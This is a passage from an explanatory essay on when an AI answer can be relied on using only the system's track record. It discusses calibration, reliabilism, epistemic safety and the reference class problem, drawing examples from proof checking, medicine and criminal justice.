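# When to rely on an AI answer that can be judged only by the system's track record

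## What can be checked about an AI answer

Relying on an AI system means acting on its answer without first confirming independently that it is right. A hospital does this when it lets an AI system decide which scans a radiologist reads first, and a ministry does it when it has a model sort thousands of letters by topic. Many of these systems are large language models, which are programs that learn from large collections of text and generate new text. They are right often enough to be useful, but readers can seldom tell from the wording when an answer is wrong.

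Sometimes a user can check an AI answer before acting on it. When nobody can, the best remaining evidence is usually the system's track record, meaning its audited results on earlier cases where the correct answer later became known.

Suppose a pharmacist asks a system whether two drugs are safe to take together, and it answers "yes" with 80% confidence. The pharmacist can check the answer by looking up the pair in a reference work. Checking the 80% requires collecting many answers given with that confidence and counting how many were right. The pharmacist's employer could also audit the system's record by counting how often it was right about drug pairs over the past year, ignoring the confidence figures. People confuse these checks, but their results can differ. A system can have an excellent record even if its confidence figures are meaningless, and a weather forecaster who is often unsure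 can have a mediocre record though the stated probabilities are accurate.

### When a direct check settles the matter

Direct checking works best where an answer is much easier to test than to produce. Citations are the plainest case. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recall a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government, with nonexistent references and a fabricated court quotation that were apparently the work of AI. Anyone who had looked up the references would have found the problem, without knowing anything about the system behind them. (Whether a real judgment supports the point for which a lawyer cites it is another matter, and takes reading.)

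Computer code allows a similar test, since a programmer can run it. *Reliabilism Applied*, an essay by sotto voce on a personal blog, describes an AI system that traces a bug to line 47 of a program, where a loop runs the wrong number of times, and recommends changing one symbol. The programmer makes the change and sees whether the program works. But a test covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try, and the essay points out that a fix can do what the programmer wanted and still open a security hole.

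Mathematics has a stricter check in Lean, which OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes as a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. An author writes the theorem and its proof in Lean, and the program accepts the file only if every step follows from what came before. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents this as a remedy for a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify everything that others publish. Once an AI-generated proof passes the checker, it can be trusted regardless of the model's track record, even if the model gets nine proofs in ten wrong.

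### One batch of proofs, partly checkable

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with claimed progress on 372 mathematical problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, which leaves roughly 400 without any. A reader can therefore check only some of the answers in this release by machine.

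Even when Lean can check a proof, a person still has to confirm that the statement in the file is the one in the paper, because Lean guarantees only the proof of the statement it is given. In an example from Xena, a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem looks right but is false. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more, but Lean counts zero among the natural numbers, and zero plus zero equals zero. Lean would reject any attempted proof of this version, but it accepts the statement itself as well formed.

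An expert spots a slip like that at a glance, but other statements are harder to read. The company Axiom recently announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions. The more common problem in the OpenAI batch was simpler. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, Xena counts around 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" would have wrongly assumed that the proof of the conjecture had been checked.

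In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results that the proof checker Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", since the believer has not worked through the argument. That is a fair point about understanding, but it matters less for reliance, because Lean applies the same rules to every proof, whoever or whatever wrote it. Lean also has a track record of its own (Xena mentions a past bug in its core), so a direct check still requires trust, but in a much older and narrower tool than a new model.

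Readers of the manuscripts without Lean code have to find a specialist or take the results on trust. OpenAI warned in its release notes that results without a Lean version might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). The day after the release, the company withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had broken the argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two depended.

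OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 722 manuscripts, or 0.4%, by the end of the first day. That figure is not an error rate, which would require a verdict on every manuscript or on a random sample of them. Until somebody supplies those verdicts, the batch has only a minimum number of failures and no track record by which to judge an answer.

### Where direct checking runs out

In many cases, the correct answer becomes known too late to help with the decision. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) includes examples of such predictions. A software program puts a person's chance of committing violence in the next several months at 26%, and a brain-scan study estimates the chance that a released offender will be rearrested within four years. The court or parole board has to decide before the outcome is known, though the outcome can later be added to a track record.

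Cost rules out many other checks. The AI company Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that ran to 13 million lines. According to Xena's post, the first attempt to compile it ran out of memory, and the job needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Few answers justify that much computing. For an everyday answer, even a short check can cost more than it saves. If a wrong answer costs $50 to put right and three answers in a hundred are wrong, leaving an answer unchecked costs $1.50 on average, which is less than the cost of ten minutes of a professional's time. This calculation requires an error rate, so even the decision not to check depends on the system's track record or a guess at it.

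People often lack the competence to judge an AI system's answer, because they tend to ask it for expertise they do not have. A programmer who could not find a bug is poorly equipped to review the system's diagnosis of it, and a patient is even less equipped to review a medical diagnosis.

Users who cannot check an answer directly often ask the system again, or reword the question, and trust the answer more if it stays the same. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) tested whether such consistency is good evidence that an answer is correct. Yorke had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics under eight reasonable set-ups, which differed in such things as instructions and examples, and compared the results with human coders' labels. On 191 questions, all eight set-ups agreed on a label that differed from the human coders' label. The right label may be arguable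 for some of these questions, as it often is with topics, but a system can still give the same wrong answer each time.

### What "80% sure" means

When an answer is hard to check, the system's stated confidence in it may help. A user can ask a language model how sure it is and will get a number. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, objects that this number is just more generated text. It argues that a model has learned how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they express it. A user would therefore need to test whether a given system's numbers mean anything.

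A single outcome cannot confirm an AI system's stated confidence, and can refute it only if the system claimed complete certainty. Suppose the system gives an answer 80% confidence and the answer turns out to be wrong. If answers given that figure are right 80% of the time, this happens one time in five. If they are right only 65% of the time, it happens about one time in three. The wrong answer therefore favours the second possibility by 35 to 20, which is only weak evidence. A right answer would favour the first possibility, but would be just as inconclusive.

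Given many answers from a system, readers can check its calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A system is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise for every other confidence level it uses.

| Stated confidence | Number of answers | Right answers, calibrated system | Right answers, overconfident system |
|---|---|---|---|
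| 60% | 200 | 120 | 100 |
| 80% | 500 | 400 | 325 |
| 95% | 300 | 285 | 255 |

Real counts would vary by chance around those in the calibrated column, but a shortfall of 75 right answers in 500 is far too large to be due to chance.

A system can be calibrated even if its confidence figures don't separate its stronger answers from its weaker ones. The calibrated system in the table was right on 805 of its 1,000 answers, and it would still have been calibrated if it had attached 80.5% to every one. *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* (2020) notes that calibration measures average performance and guarantees nothing about any individual probability.

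If no case ever repeats exactly, no procedure can decide from a finite set of outcomes, however large, whether a forecaster's forecasts are right case by case. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) proves this for forecasters that always give the same forecast for the same case, setting aside standards so loose as to be trivial. An older theorem, which *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) attributes to Sandroni, shows that if a test of outcomes is certain to pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, a forecaster without that knowledge can pass it too. Some tests can tell these two forecasters apart when both take them, which may help a buyer choosing between two systems.

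In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each, and asked for a probability with every answer. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. An answer given at 90% scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, so lower scores are better. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing randomly among four options and giving each guess a probability of 25%.

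ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model, right on 82.7% of questions, was not the best calibrated. This is thin support for their conclusion, since both that model and the winner had a Brier score of 0.103. The score also rewards accuracy along with calibration, so it does not separate the two cleanly. The five models below the guessing baseline are better evidence: several of them had reasonable accuracy and would have scored better by admitting less certainty. The models at the top are evidence too, against writing off stated confidence as mere text. Their figures did carry information, about as much as those of the one human volunteer who took the test. All 15 models are older than the current leading ones, and a user of a newer system would have to run the test afresh.

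### The record and the people who decide

Only the system's track record is left to check. Suppose an AI system has answered 10,000 questions, and auditors who established the correct answer to each found that it got 9,700 right and 300 wrong. The system has just answered another question, and somebody has to act on the answer before anyone can check it.

A 97% success rate is much better evidence than a confident tone, but it measures how the system did on other questions. Another system with the same success rate could disagree with it on as many as 6% of questions. If the new question is one of them, at least one of the systems is wrong, even though their records are equally good. In Yorke's experiment, the accuracy of the eight set-ups ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, yet 24.3% of the questions received different labels depending on the set-up.

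The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has to decide what to do with each new answer. It might be a hospital, a law firm or a ministry. It can see every question and answer from its own use of the system, and it can pay for an audit. But it usually did not build the model, and it may know little about what the provider, the company that built it, has tested or changed.

The professional who receives the answer sees the case directly, often in detail that never reached the system. A doctor may know, for example, that a patient is unusual. But one doctor sees too few answers to measure how often the system is wrong. At this error rate, someone who consults the system ten times a week would get around fifteen wrong answers a year and might never hear about most of them, so personal experience is a poor substitute for the audit.

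A regulator can compare many deployers and providers and demand documents from all of them, but it rarely sees individual cases and often sees only the figures that others chose to compute. Yorke, who also analysed 37 British and European Union policy documents, found that EU rules make providers do much of the testing but largely let them choose what to measure and what score is good enough. The British documents put more weight on public bodies checking their own use. Such choices can change the headline figure substantially. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed, the main set-up's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0% with no labels changed. A regulator who received only the second figure would have an accurate result, but only for a selected part of the work.

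Each of them holds part of the evidence, and none can look up the answer. Philosophers disagree about whether a source's reliability is enough to justify believing a particular claim it makes. Statisticians would want to know which past cases resemble the new one, and a deployer might prefer to act only on answers above a certain confidence level. The two underlying questions are what anyone may conclude about answer 10,001 from 9,700 successes and 300 failures, and what rule, fixed in advance, should govern that answer and others like it.

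## Does a good record justify believing a single answer?

A good track record can justify believing a single answer if the record comes from similar cases and the user has no sign that the new case is different. But the user may still not know that the answer is right, and the record may not be enough to justify acting on it. Philosophers writing about AI often argue about belief, knowledge and action together, and separating these questions reduces some of their disagreements.

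For the system that got 9,700 of 10,000 questions right, the argument for believing its next answer runs as follows:

1. The system is usually right about questions of this kind.
2. This answer came from the system, in response to such a question.
3. A belief is justified if it comes from a process that is usually right, even if nobody knows how the process works.
4. So a user who believes this answer is justified in believing it.

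A belief can be justified without being proved. If a station board is nearly always accurate, someone who believes the departure time it shows is justified, even if that time is wrong.

### Is the belief justified?

Process reliabilism is the view that a reliable process is enough to justify a belief. In its founding paper, *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), Goldman left open whether people with justified beliefs can always state the justification, although this is commonly assumed. Goldman found that several older accounts counted plainly unjustified beliefs as justified. On one account, a belief is justified whenever the believer cannot doubt it, so people too much in awe of the presidency to doubt Richard Nixon during Watergate were justified in trusting him. On another, a belief is justified whenever it could not possibly be false, so someone who reaches a difficult mathematical truth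 by confused reasoning is justified in believing it. Goldman concluded that these accounts went wrong by ignoring how the person came to hold the belief. Reliabilists ask whether the process that produced the belief tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones.

Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, explain the idea with an example from Richard Feldman. A novice and an expert birdwatcher both correctly identify a bird as a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice was guessing, so only the expert's belief is justified, even though the expert could not describe the mental steps behind it. Smart and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a well-trained image classifier. They think that people who rely on machine learning are mostly reliabilists already, even if they don't know the term.

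A well-known objection to reliabilism concerns a clairvoyant whose hunches are nearly always right. As Rabinowitz (2006) explains in *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief*, most of us would hesitate to call such beliefs justified, which suggests that reliability alone is not enough. We hesitate most if the clairvoyant has no evidence that the hunches are any good. Someone who trusts an AI system without knowing its record is in much the same position. An audited record gives the user a reason to think the system reliable, so it should largely satisfy both reliabilists and their critics.

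The premise that the system is "usually right" also needs care, because it covers cases that nobody has counted. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, defends a version of the theory for algorithms, called computational reliabilism. On this view, an output is justified if a reliable algorithmic system produced it, and reliability is a tendency to give true outputs across an appropriate range of cases. A success count is evidence of that tendency, but the two can come apart. (Which range is appropriate is a hard question in itself, known to philosophers as the generality problem.)

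Durán therefore asks for "reliability indicators" of three types. Technical indicators include accuracy, how developers collected the data and how the program handles errors. Scientific indicators concern whether the system properly uses the concepts and theories of its field. Social indicators come from outside scrutiny, such as attempts to replicate results, clinical trials and debate among experts. Durán compares this to trust in a microscope, which rests on the laws of optics, the observer's skill and a scientific community that can dispute the observer's reports.

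Durán's main example of a good score without good support is a neural network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people with no convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a measure of how well it ranked one group above the other. Durán treats this as being right about 95% of the time, but ranking and accuracy are different measures. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had apparently found a real pattern in the original photographs. But the network had no concept of crime beyond the labels, and no theory connected crime with the distance between a person's eyes.

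Durán concludes that the network's verdicts would be unjustified however accurate it was. This seems to go further than reliabilism allows. If the network performed this well on new people of every sort, a plain reliabilist would have to accept its verdicts as justified, however distasteful that might be. It is easier to defend the weaker conclusion that the network's score may well be poor evidence about anyone outside that collection of photographs. There is no known reason why faces should reveal criminality, so the pattern may exist only in those photographs. The other indicators matter because they help show whether a success rate will carry over to new cases.

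Computational reliabilism's safeguards work best in fields with settled standards. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, object that computational reliabilism may presuppose what it is meant to supply. Two of the safeguards in an earlier version were expert knowledge and a history of successful use, but machine learning can unsettle the standards by which experts judge success. In criminal justice, for example, people still dispute how much weight a judge should give to an algorithm's risk estimate, and expert acceptance is weak evidence while experts disagree about those standards.

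### One terrible error in a good record

In a 2020 lecture, the philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that a count of successes leaves out how bad the failures are. He thought a single egregious error, too rare to affect the success rate, could be enough to end trust in a system. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* takes this seriously and gives the example of a face-recognition tool that has always identified the right suspect. One day it places an innocent person at the scene of a crime, with no DNA evidence to correct it. Such an error hardly changes the success rate. For example, if 9,700 of 10,000 answers were right, one more error would lower the rate from 97% to 96.99%. Yet many people would no longer be willing to rely on the face-recognition tool.

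Durán's other example is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch. A guidance module had failed to convert a 64-bit number representing the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format, because the number exceeded 32,767, the largest value that format can hold. Engineers had reused the module from Ariane 4, where it had worked, without adequately checking that it suited the new rocket.

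These examples support different conclusions. The Ariane 5 failure exposed a fault that would have recurred on any similar flight and showed that the successes on Ariane 4 had been a poor guide. A harmless overflow in the same module would have shown the same, so the seriousness of the error hardly matters. The face-recognition error is serious because it harms an innocent suspect, but that alone does not make the tool's next identification less likely to be right. The harm is a reason to change what the police may do on the basis of a match. Humphreys's argument does not distinguish errors that reveal a fault from errors that do great harm. Durán notes that Humphreys gave no test for which errors count as serious, and he leaves that question to the relevant community of experts.

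In reply, Durán first distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. If the system makes the same terrible error when rerun under similar conditions, the error is probably systematic. If not, it may have been bad luck, and Durán would still call the system reliable. Rerunning a system is a sensible way to look for a fault, though one of the paper's reviewers pointed out that it isn't always possible, as with a rocket that has destroyed itself. Failure to reproduce an error is a less convincing reason to excuse it. A language model that gives a dangerous answer once in every thousand attempts has that failure rate whether or not anyone can reproduce a particular failure.

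For systematic errors, the remedy depends on what went wrong. A face-recognition system tested on bare faces may fail when people start wearing surgical masks. Durán would suspend trust in the system until people stop wearing masks or developers adapt it, rather than abandon that trust altogether. Where people relied on a bad indicator, as with the criminal faces, they must give it up once a better one is available. The hardest cases are those where nobody thought of the relevant check. NarxCare, which scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a patient, Kathryn, because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. For such cases, Durán proposes expert debate and human checks of critical outputs like this one, since checking every output would defeat the purpose of the system.

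This is a good answer to the claim that one serious error must always end trust. Errors are inevitable, and Durán fairly asks whether Humphreys wants more certainty than any theory of justification could offer. But it gives less help to a person who has to use the next answer, because most of the remedies begin after someone has noticed a failure. The one that might have helped Kathryn in time, looking at her medical history, is a direct check of the answer. Durán concedes that the conditions probably do not cover every case.

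### Is it knowledge?

A belief can be true and justified and still fall short of knowledge. Suppose you hold a ticket in a national lottery and believe, because of the odds, that it has lost. You are almost certainly right, but most philosophers would say you do not know it until you have seen the result. *Generative AI is untrustworthy* (Pritchard, 2026) explains this by requiring knowledge to be "safe", meaning that the belief could not easily have been false. Your belief about the ticket is not safe, because the ticket would have won if a few balls had fallen differently. A belief based on a respected newspaper's report of the result is safe, because the newspaper takes care to print the right numbers.

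Pritchard argues that generative AI is reliable but unsafe, because its imitation of expert answers generally produces true statements but can easily produce false ones. These systems sometimes invent facts and sources, and usually withdraw them as soon as a user objects, which Pritchard takes as a sign of indifference to truth. Pritchard concludes that trusting such a system does not give people knowledge, however high its success rate. They can still gain knowledge with its help if they have independent support for what it tells them.

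Much of this conclusion doesn't depend on any claim about generative AI. Someone who believes answer 10,001 only because 97% of earlier answers were right is much like the ticket holder, since the answer could easily have been among the other 3%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes a method's global reliability, over all or many of its uses, from its local reliability in situations close to the one at hand. A track record measures something like global reliability, while safety concerns local reliability. The philosopher Jonathan Adler has also used a lottery case to attack reliabilism about justification, but it is less persuasive there. The ticket holder's belief seems perfectly reasonable, though it lacks the connection with the actual draw that the newspaper provides.

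The part of Pritchard's argument that is specific to generative AI is less well supported. Pritchard gives no error rates and treats the technology as a single class, although a system that answers from a maintained drug database may go wrong much less easily than one that answers from memory. Some of the evidence is also old. Pritchard argues that AI does not really see images because changes invisible to the human eye can ruin its descriptions, and cites a 2019 study.

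It is also unclear how much safety adds to a low error rate. Pritchard imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but nearly fails on every jump because of a flaw. Nobody would want it. Pritchard says that skydivers carry a second parachute for safety in this sense, not because the first is unreliable. But if the spare is equally reliable and fails independently, it also reduces the chance of disaster from one in 100 to one in 10,000, and that is enough reason to carry it.

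Fragility matters more when conditions change, because a parachute that barely opens in calm air may not open in wind. Auditors can test an AI system for fragility by altering irrelevant details and checking whether the answers change. Overall accuracy can hide such changes, as it did in Yorke's experiment with parliamentary questions. Grote and colleagues report that other philosophers have begun to connect safety with this kind of robustness.

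A deployer often does not need to know that each answer is correct. A ministry that sorts letters by topic, for example, only needs to know that few enough labels are wrong. Knowing that a particular answer is correct matters more when a professional passes it on. A pharmacist who tells a patient "these are safe together" is vouching for that pair of drugs, and the patient will probably assume that somebody has checked.

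### May anyone act on it?

Whether to act on a belief depends partly on what happens if it is wrong. Suppose acting on a right answer saves $10 of work and acting on a wrong one does $100 of damage. With a 97% success rate, acting gains $6.70 per answer on average. If a wrong answer does $10,000 of damage instead, acting loses about $290 per answer on average, even though the evidence for each answer is the same.

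Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, make justification depend on the stakes. In a well-known example they use, a driver passes a crowded bank on a Friday and remembers that it opens on Saturdays. If missing the deposit would mean only a small fine, we might say that the driver knows the bank will be open tomorrow. If it would be disastrous, we would expect the driver to check the opening hours first. Schmidt and Blatt infer that a process needs a higher success rate to count as reliable when more is at stake. They acknowledge that philosophers dispute this, but a deployer does not have to settle the dispute, because keeping one standard for belief and a stricter one for risky actions leads to the same precautions without oddly implying that evidence gets weaker as the stakes rise.

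The process that produces a belief includes the person who reads the output, so the same system can be part of a reliable process for one user and an unreliable one for another. Schmidt and Blatt discuss a rescue robot whose screen might label an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may take this as beyond doubt, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The robot can also map radiation, but it is designed to detect radiation from solid objects, and a police officer who doesn't know this could misjudge a contaminated laboratory. A system can therefore be right 97% of the time without its users being right that often. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes treating the performance of the human-AI team as a reliability indicator in its own right.

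Few users could make such an assessment themselves. Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it, using a document in which developers list their main design choices, the problems they expect and what they have done about them. This proposal loses some of the original appeal of reliabilism, which was that nobody had to look inside the system. But developers can list their design choices much more easily than they can explain every output.

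Some objections to acting on an AI answer would remain even if the answer were almost certainly right. Smart and colleagues accept that reliability can justify belief in a machine's output, but argue that decisions with serious consequences for people also need moral justification. The people affected must be able to challenge the decision, and someone must be answerable for it. Their example is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. A prisoner cannot present extenuating circumstances to the program, and its score reflects how often people with similar data were rearrested. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) similarly observes that a rejected credit card applicant who asks "why?" wants reasons that would justify the refusal, not just an account of what caused it.

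A prisoner can object to a current chatbot's answer, and the chatbot may change it, so what Smart and colleagues wrote in 2020, that nobody could argue with a machine-learning model, is no longer quite true. But this is not an appeal, because nobody has to consider the objection properly or answer for the result. The human procedures that Smart and colleagues proposed putting around the model would still be needed.

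The philosopher Alex John London made the opposing case in 2019, arguing that doctors should judge a medical AI system by careful testing rather than by whether anyone can explain it. Medicine has long worked this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain after decades of use. Trusting plausible explanations has also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Doctors who insist on an explainable system when a more accurate one is available may miss diagnoses for no benefit.

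Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that clinicians may prefer systems they can interpret, even if those systems are somewhat less accurate. This preference gives designers a reason to build interpretable systems, but it does not show that patients do better with them. Blackman (2025) reviewed both sides of the debate and found a compelling case against unexplained systems that act autonomously, but not against all unexplained medical AI.

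London's argument and that of Smart and colleagues are more compatible than they look. A doctor who prescribes lithium cannot fully explain how it works, but can still discuss the decision with the patient and take responsibility for it. The patient needs a reason to use the drug, and good trial results provide one. A good record would be a much weaker answer to a prisoner who says that the score ignores something important about the case.

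London also insists that a system be used only for the exact task on which it was tested. In one study, a neural network predicted which pneumonia patients would die, and rated those with asthma as lower risk than other patients. The rating was accurate because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. A doctor could justifiably believe that an asthma patient would probably survive with the usual treatment, but sending the patient home because of that prediction could have been fatal.

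The same condition limits the comparison with drugs. Lithium is a single substance that trials test for a stated use, but a general-purpose language model will answer almost any question. A hospital that has tested the model on drug interactions has learned little about how well it reads scans. London's argument supports relying on unexplained systems only for tasks they have been tested on, which excludes much of what people ask chatbots every day.

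## Which record applies: the choice of reference class

Whether anyone has tested a system on a given task depends on what counts as the same task. Suppose the 10,000 questions on which the system scored 97% were all about drug interactions. An auditor finds that 9,000 were routine, involving common drugs and ordinary adult patients, and 1,000 were unusual, involving rare drugs, infants or patients with failing kidneys.

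| Questions | Number | Right | Wrong | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,000 | 8,910 | 90 | 99% |
| Unusual | 1,000 | 790 | 210 | 79% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,700 | 300 | 97% |

The unusual questions make up a tenth of the total but account for 70% of the errors. A pharmacist who asks about an infant and relies on the overall figure will expect 3 wrong answers in a hundred, but the rate for such questions is 21 in a hundred. The overall figure also depends on the mix of questions. At a children's hospital where half the questions are unusual, the same system would answer about 89% correctly.

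A reference class is the group of past cases whose error rate someone applies to a new case. Every case belongs to many such groups, and their error rates usually differ. The reference class problem is that the counts alone do not determine which rate to use. The choice looks easy in the table because each question is either routine or unusual, but not both. It is harder when a case belongs to two groups that only partly overlap.

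### Alfred at the rodeo

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates this with a case the philosopher Bolinger adapted from an older puzzle about proof in court. A thousand people attend a rodeo, but only ten pay. Ten of those present are Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. One of those present, Alfred, is a Canadian former Boy Scout. How likely is it that he did not pay?

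The probability that Alfred did not pay is 0.99 if he is judged as one of the crowd, 0.10 as a scout, and 0.33 as a Canadian. The best class would be Canadian scouts, but Alfred is its only member, so the class has no record.

The exact counts settle this version of the case. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians would make eleven people, but only ten people paid, so one of them must be both a scout and a Canadian. That can only be Alfred, so he paid. This proof would fail if one more person in the crowd had paid, although the three rates would stay the same to two decimal places. The puzzle therefore remains, but it helps to know both the groups' rates and how the groups overlap.

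A hospital can easily be in the same position. Its system may be right on 99% of questions about ibuprofen and 79% of questions about infants, but nobody has yet asked it about ibuprofen for an infant.

If a probability is a frequency, Alfred's probability is a share of some group, so it depends on the group chosen. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that switching to another interpretation of probability does not help, because versions of the other main interpretations have the same problem. The classical interpretation counts equally possible outcomes, and somebody has to decide how to divide the outcomes up. The logical interpretation treats a probability as a measure of how strongly the evidence supports a claim, so it changes with what one counts as evidence. A propensity is the tendency of a set-up to produce a result, and any real set-up fits many descriptions.

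Treating probability as a degree of belief, as subjectivists do, does not avoid the choice of reference class. The gatekeeper can simply believe to degree 0.4 that Alfred did not pay, but a number that is not based on the facts does not help him decide whether to throw Alfred out. Once he tries to fit his belief to the facts, he has the same three rates to choose from. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) makes a similar point against the proposal to treat individual probabilities as degrees of belief, and locates the real difficulty in deciding which objective considerations should constrain those beliefs.

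### The narrowest class with enough data

The usual advice, from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This works well for the table above, where a pharmacist should use the 99% figure for a routine question and the 79% figure for an unusual one.

Following the advice further soon leaves too few questions in each group. Suppose the auditor records ten yes-or-no features of each question, such as whether the patient is over 65 or takes more than five drugs. These define 1,024 groups, so 10,000 questions leave fewer than ten in each on average. If the system's long-run error rate in a group is 21%, ten questions from that group would still show no errors about one time in ten. With a few more features, most questions would be alone in their group, like Alfred.

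The advice also gives no way to choose between two classes when neither contains the other and there is no data on their overlap. Another philosopher, Wesley Salmon, wanted a class so uniform that no further division of it would change the rate. Roth and Tolbert object that nobody can use a finite amount of data to find such a class, or even to confirm that they have one.

Choosing the right features for a reference class matters as much as having many of them. Roth and Tolbert recall an incident at the Cosmos Club in Washington, where a white woman handed her coat check to a Black historian, who was a member, and ordered him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were Black and few of its members were, so her assumption that he was an attendant had some statistical support. But every attendant wore a uniform, and a glance at his clothes would have given her a much better reference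 class for him.

### The same problem for reliabilists

Reliabilism faces a version of the same problem. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) describe Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near the house. Light enters her eyes, and events in her brain produce the belief. That sequence occurs only once, and only a repeatable type of process can have a success rate, such as being right 97% of the time.

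Smith's process belongs to many types. It is a case of forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable, and of recognising a maple by its leaves, which is more reliable. Because Smith sees the tree through a pane of glass, it is also a case of identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is usually unreliable. Reliabilists have to say which type's success rate decides whether Smith's belief is justified. This "generality problem" is Alfred's problem with types of process in place of groups of people, and Conee and Feldman compare the two.

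Everyday descriptions of a process are too broad to settle which record applies. "Brief and hasty scanning" is good enough for seeing that there is a tree in the yard but not for counting its leaves. "Asking the chatbot" is also too broad, because it covers both checking a spelling and working out a dose.

Conee and Feldman require any solution to follow a general principle, give plausible verdicts and rely on the process itself rather than on a prior judgment about which beliefs have good evidence. They compare a theory without such a principle to the claim that a horse wins a race because it is "the suitable type" of horse, when the theorist decides which type is suitable after seeing the winner. AI providers can do much the same by reporting the success rate for whichever group of questions their system answered best. Naming the class before anyone looks at the results prevents this.

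They conclude that the prospects for a solution are "worse than bleak". That verdict is about a theory that has to cover every belief anyone might hold. A hospital needs only a class that predicts the errors on its own questions well enough for it to decide what to do with the answers.

### Over what range is an AI system reliable?

AI systems make the problem worse because they can be excellent on one range of inputs and useless just outside it. In 2019, Alcorn and colleagues tested an image classifier on pictures of vehicles. It recognised the vehicles perfectly in their usual positions, but when they were rotated it misclassified 97% of the possible poses. It labelled an overturned school bus as a snowplough, and a motor scooter doing a wheelie as a parachute.

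A recent argument about reliabilism and AI starts from such failures. Nearly every classifier would be unreliable if it were scored on all possible inputs, most of which are not pictures of anything. Yet when a good classifier labels an ordinary photograph of an upright bus as a bus, the user can surely be justified in believing the label. Justification must therefore depend on the classifier's reliability over a limited range of inputs.

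In every case, the user reads the label and believes it, so nothing in the user's thinking distinguishes a narrower process, such as "believing the classifier about upright vehicles", that would give the same result. And if any factor that affects success may define a process, we can keep dividing until one class contains only right answers and another only wrong ones. For example, someone who multiplies numbers by adding them gets the right answer to two times two. The method has a perfect record in that class, but this is no reason to trust it.

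Somebody then has to fix the range, and the obvious candidates have defects:

- **The data on which developers trained the system.** Developers often overlook ordinary cases when they collect it.
- **The uses that the designers intended.** They may have hoped for too much, or too little, as with GPT-3, an early large language model that proved useful for more tasks than its designers had probably planned.
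- **Normal use.** In 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru tested programs that classify people's gender from photographs. Accuracy was around 99% for white men and as low as 65.3% for the worst-served group. All of these were normal faces, so a record for "normal use" would mix them together.

The reference class proposed in the argument itself starts with plausible inputs that resemble the case at hand, then narrows to answers with similar content. For the answer "these drugs are safe together", it would include questions the system answered with "safe" and questions it should have answered that way. The first group alone is more useful to a pharmacist who has just read "safe", because a false alarm about another pair of drugs is little evidence about this one.

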